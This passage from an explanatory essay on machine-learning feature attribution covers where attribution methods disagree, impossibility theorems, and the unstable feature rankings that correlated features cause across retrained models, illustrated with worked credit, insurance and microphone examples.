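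Knowing the cause makes this a better test than judging by eye, but the distance can be lower for a blank map than for one that finds the trigger. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average distance of 0.05. A map with 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else shows clearly where the trigger is, but its distance is worse, at about 0.07. The map of the trigger also doesn't show how much each trigger pixel contributes, so it can't confirm the sizes that completeness is supposed to make meaningful.

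### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often disagree, so people who lack ground truth often can't rely on agreement between methods for reassurance. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a ranking of five features, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives a correlation of exactly 0.5, so disagreements of this size can easily change which feature ranks first.

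In some of these disagreements, both results are correct. For the credit score at x = 3, the gradient is −2 because a small increase in x would lower the score, while the contribution is +3 because it measures the effect of moving x all the way from the baseline. Two complete methods can also disagree because they use different baselines or divide an interaction differently.

The impossibility theorem does not show that its requirements conflict, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. Integrated gradients and the interventional version of SHAP are each complete and linear. The proof also uses additive models, on which these two methods agree exactly if they share baselines. Both would return +3 for the flat model and for the falling one, so their agreement would not help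 someone decide whether to raise x.

### Correlated features and retrained models

A recent theorem has a similar name but uses "complete" in another sense. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking reflects the model it describes, and a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained from a different random starting point. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. It has nothing to do with whether contributions add up to the output difference. (Caraker and colleagues also describe the 2024 theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong for the same reason as before.)

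If two features carry nearly the same information, some training runs produce a model that relies more on one, and other runs produce a model that relies more on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes from run to run, so a stable ranking that must put one feature above the other will be wrong about some of the models.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal for every driver in an insurer's data. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions for all of these drivers. For the input (3, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3) respectively. Each attribution adds up to 6 and correctly describes its model. The models' predictions would differ only for drivers whose two values were unequal.

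Caraker and colleagues study global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value of each feature over a dataset. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their main example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs, income can rank first by SHAP in about half the runs and the debt ratio in the other half.

How unevenly importance is split between correlated features also depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, one formula gives the ratio of the dominant feature's importance to that of a correlated feature as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. A correlation of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 2.8, even though the two features are equally informative. Lasso, a linear method that drops redundant features, can assign all the importance to one of them. In random forests, which build their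 trees independently, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their feature importances. With at least 25 models, the order of two features changes in fewer than 1% of cases. The ranking is stable because it leaves features with equivalent roles tied instead of ordering every pair.

Signed attributions are linear in the model, so their average across two models is the attribution for the average of those models. Here, the average of (6, 0) and (0, 6) is (3, 3), which is the right explanation if the insurer sets premiums with the average model. If the insurer uses only the model 2x₁, (3, 3) is stable but wrong, because x₂ has no effect on anyone's premium.

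When features are correlated, a feature can also matter to the model without being related to the outcome on its own. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum (x₁), and another records only the hum (x₂). A good model of the voice is F = x₁ − x₂. For readings of 5 and 3 and a zero baseline, the contributions are 5 and −3. The second reading alone has no connection with the voice, but subtracting it removes the hum. The −3 is therefore correct as a description of the model, though it is a mistake by a stricter standard that counts a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome.

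Caraker and colleagues conclude that collinearity makes SHAP audits for indirect discrimination unreliable, because the result can depend on the training run. This is a good reason not to generalise from one model to the data, or to the next model trained on them. But they accept that SHAP computes the correct values for each model. An auditor who finds that the insurer's current model relies on postcode has learned something about the premiums customers are paying, but has to repeat the check whenever the insurer retrains the model.
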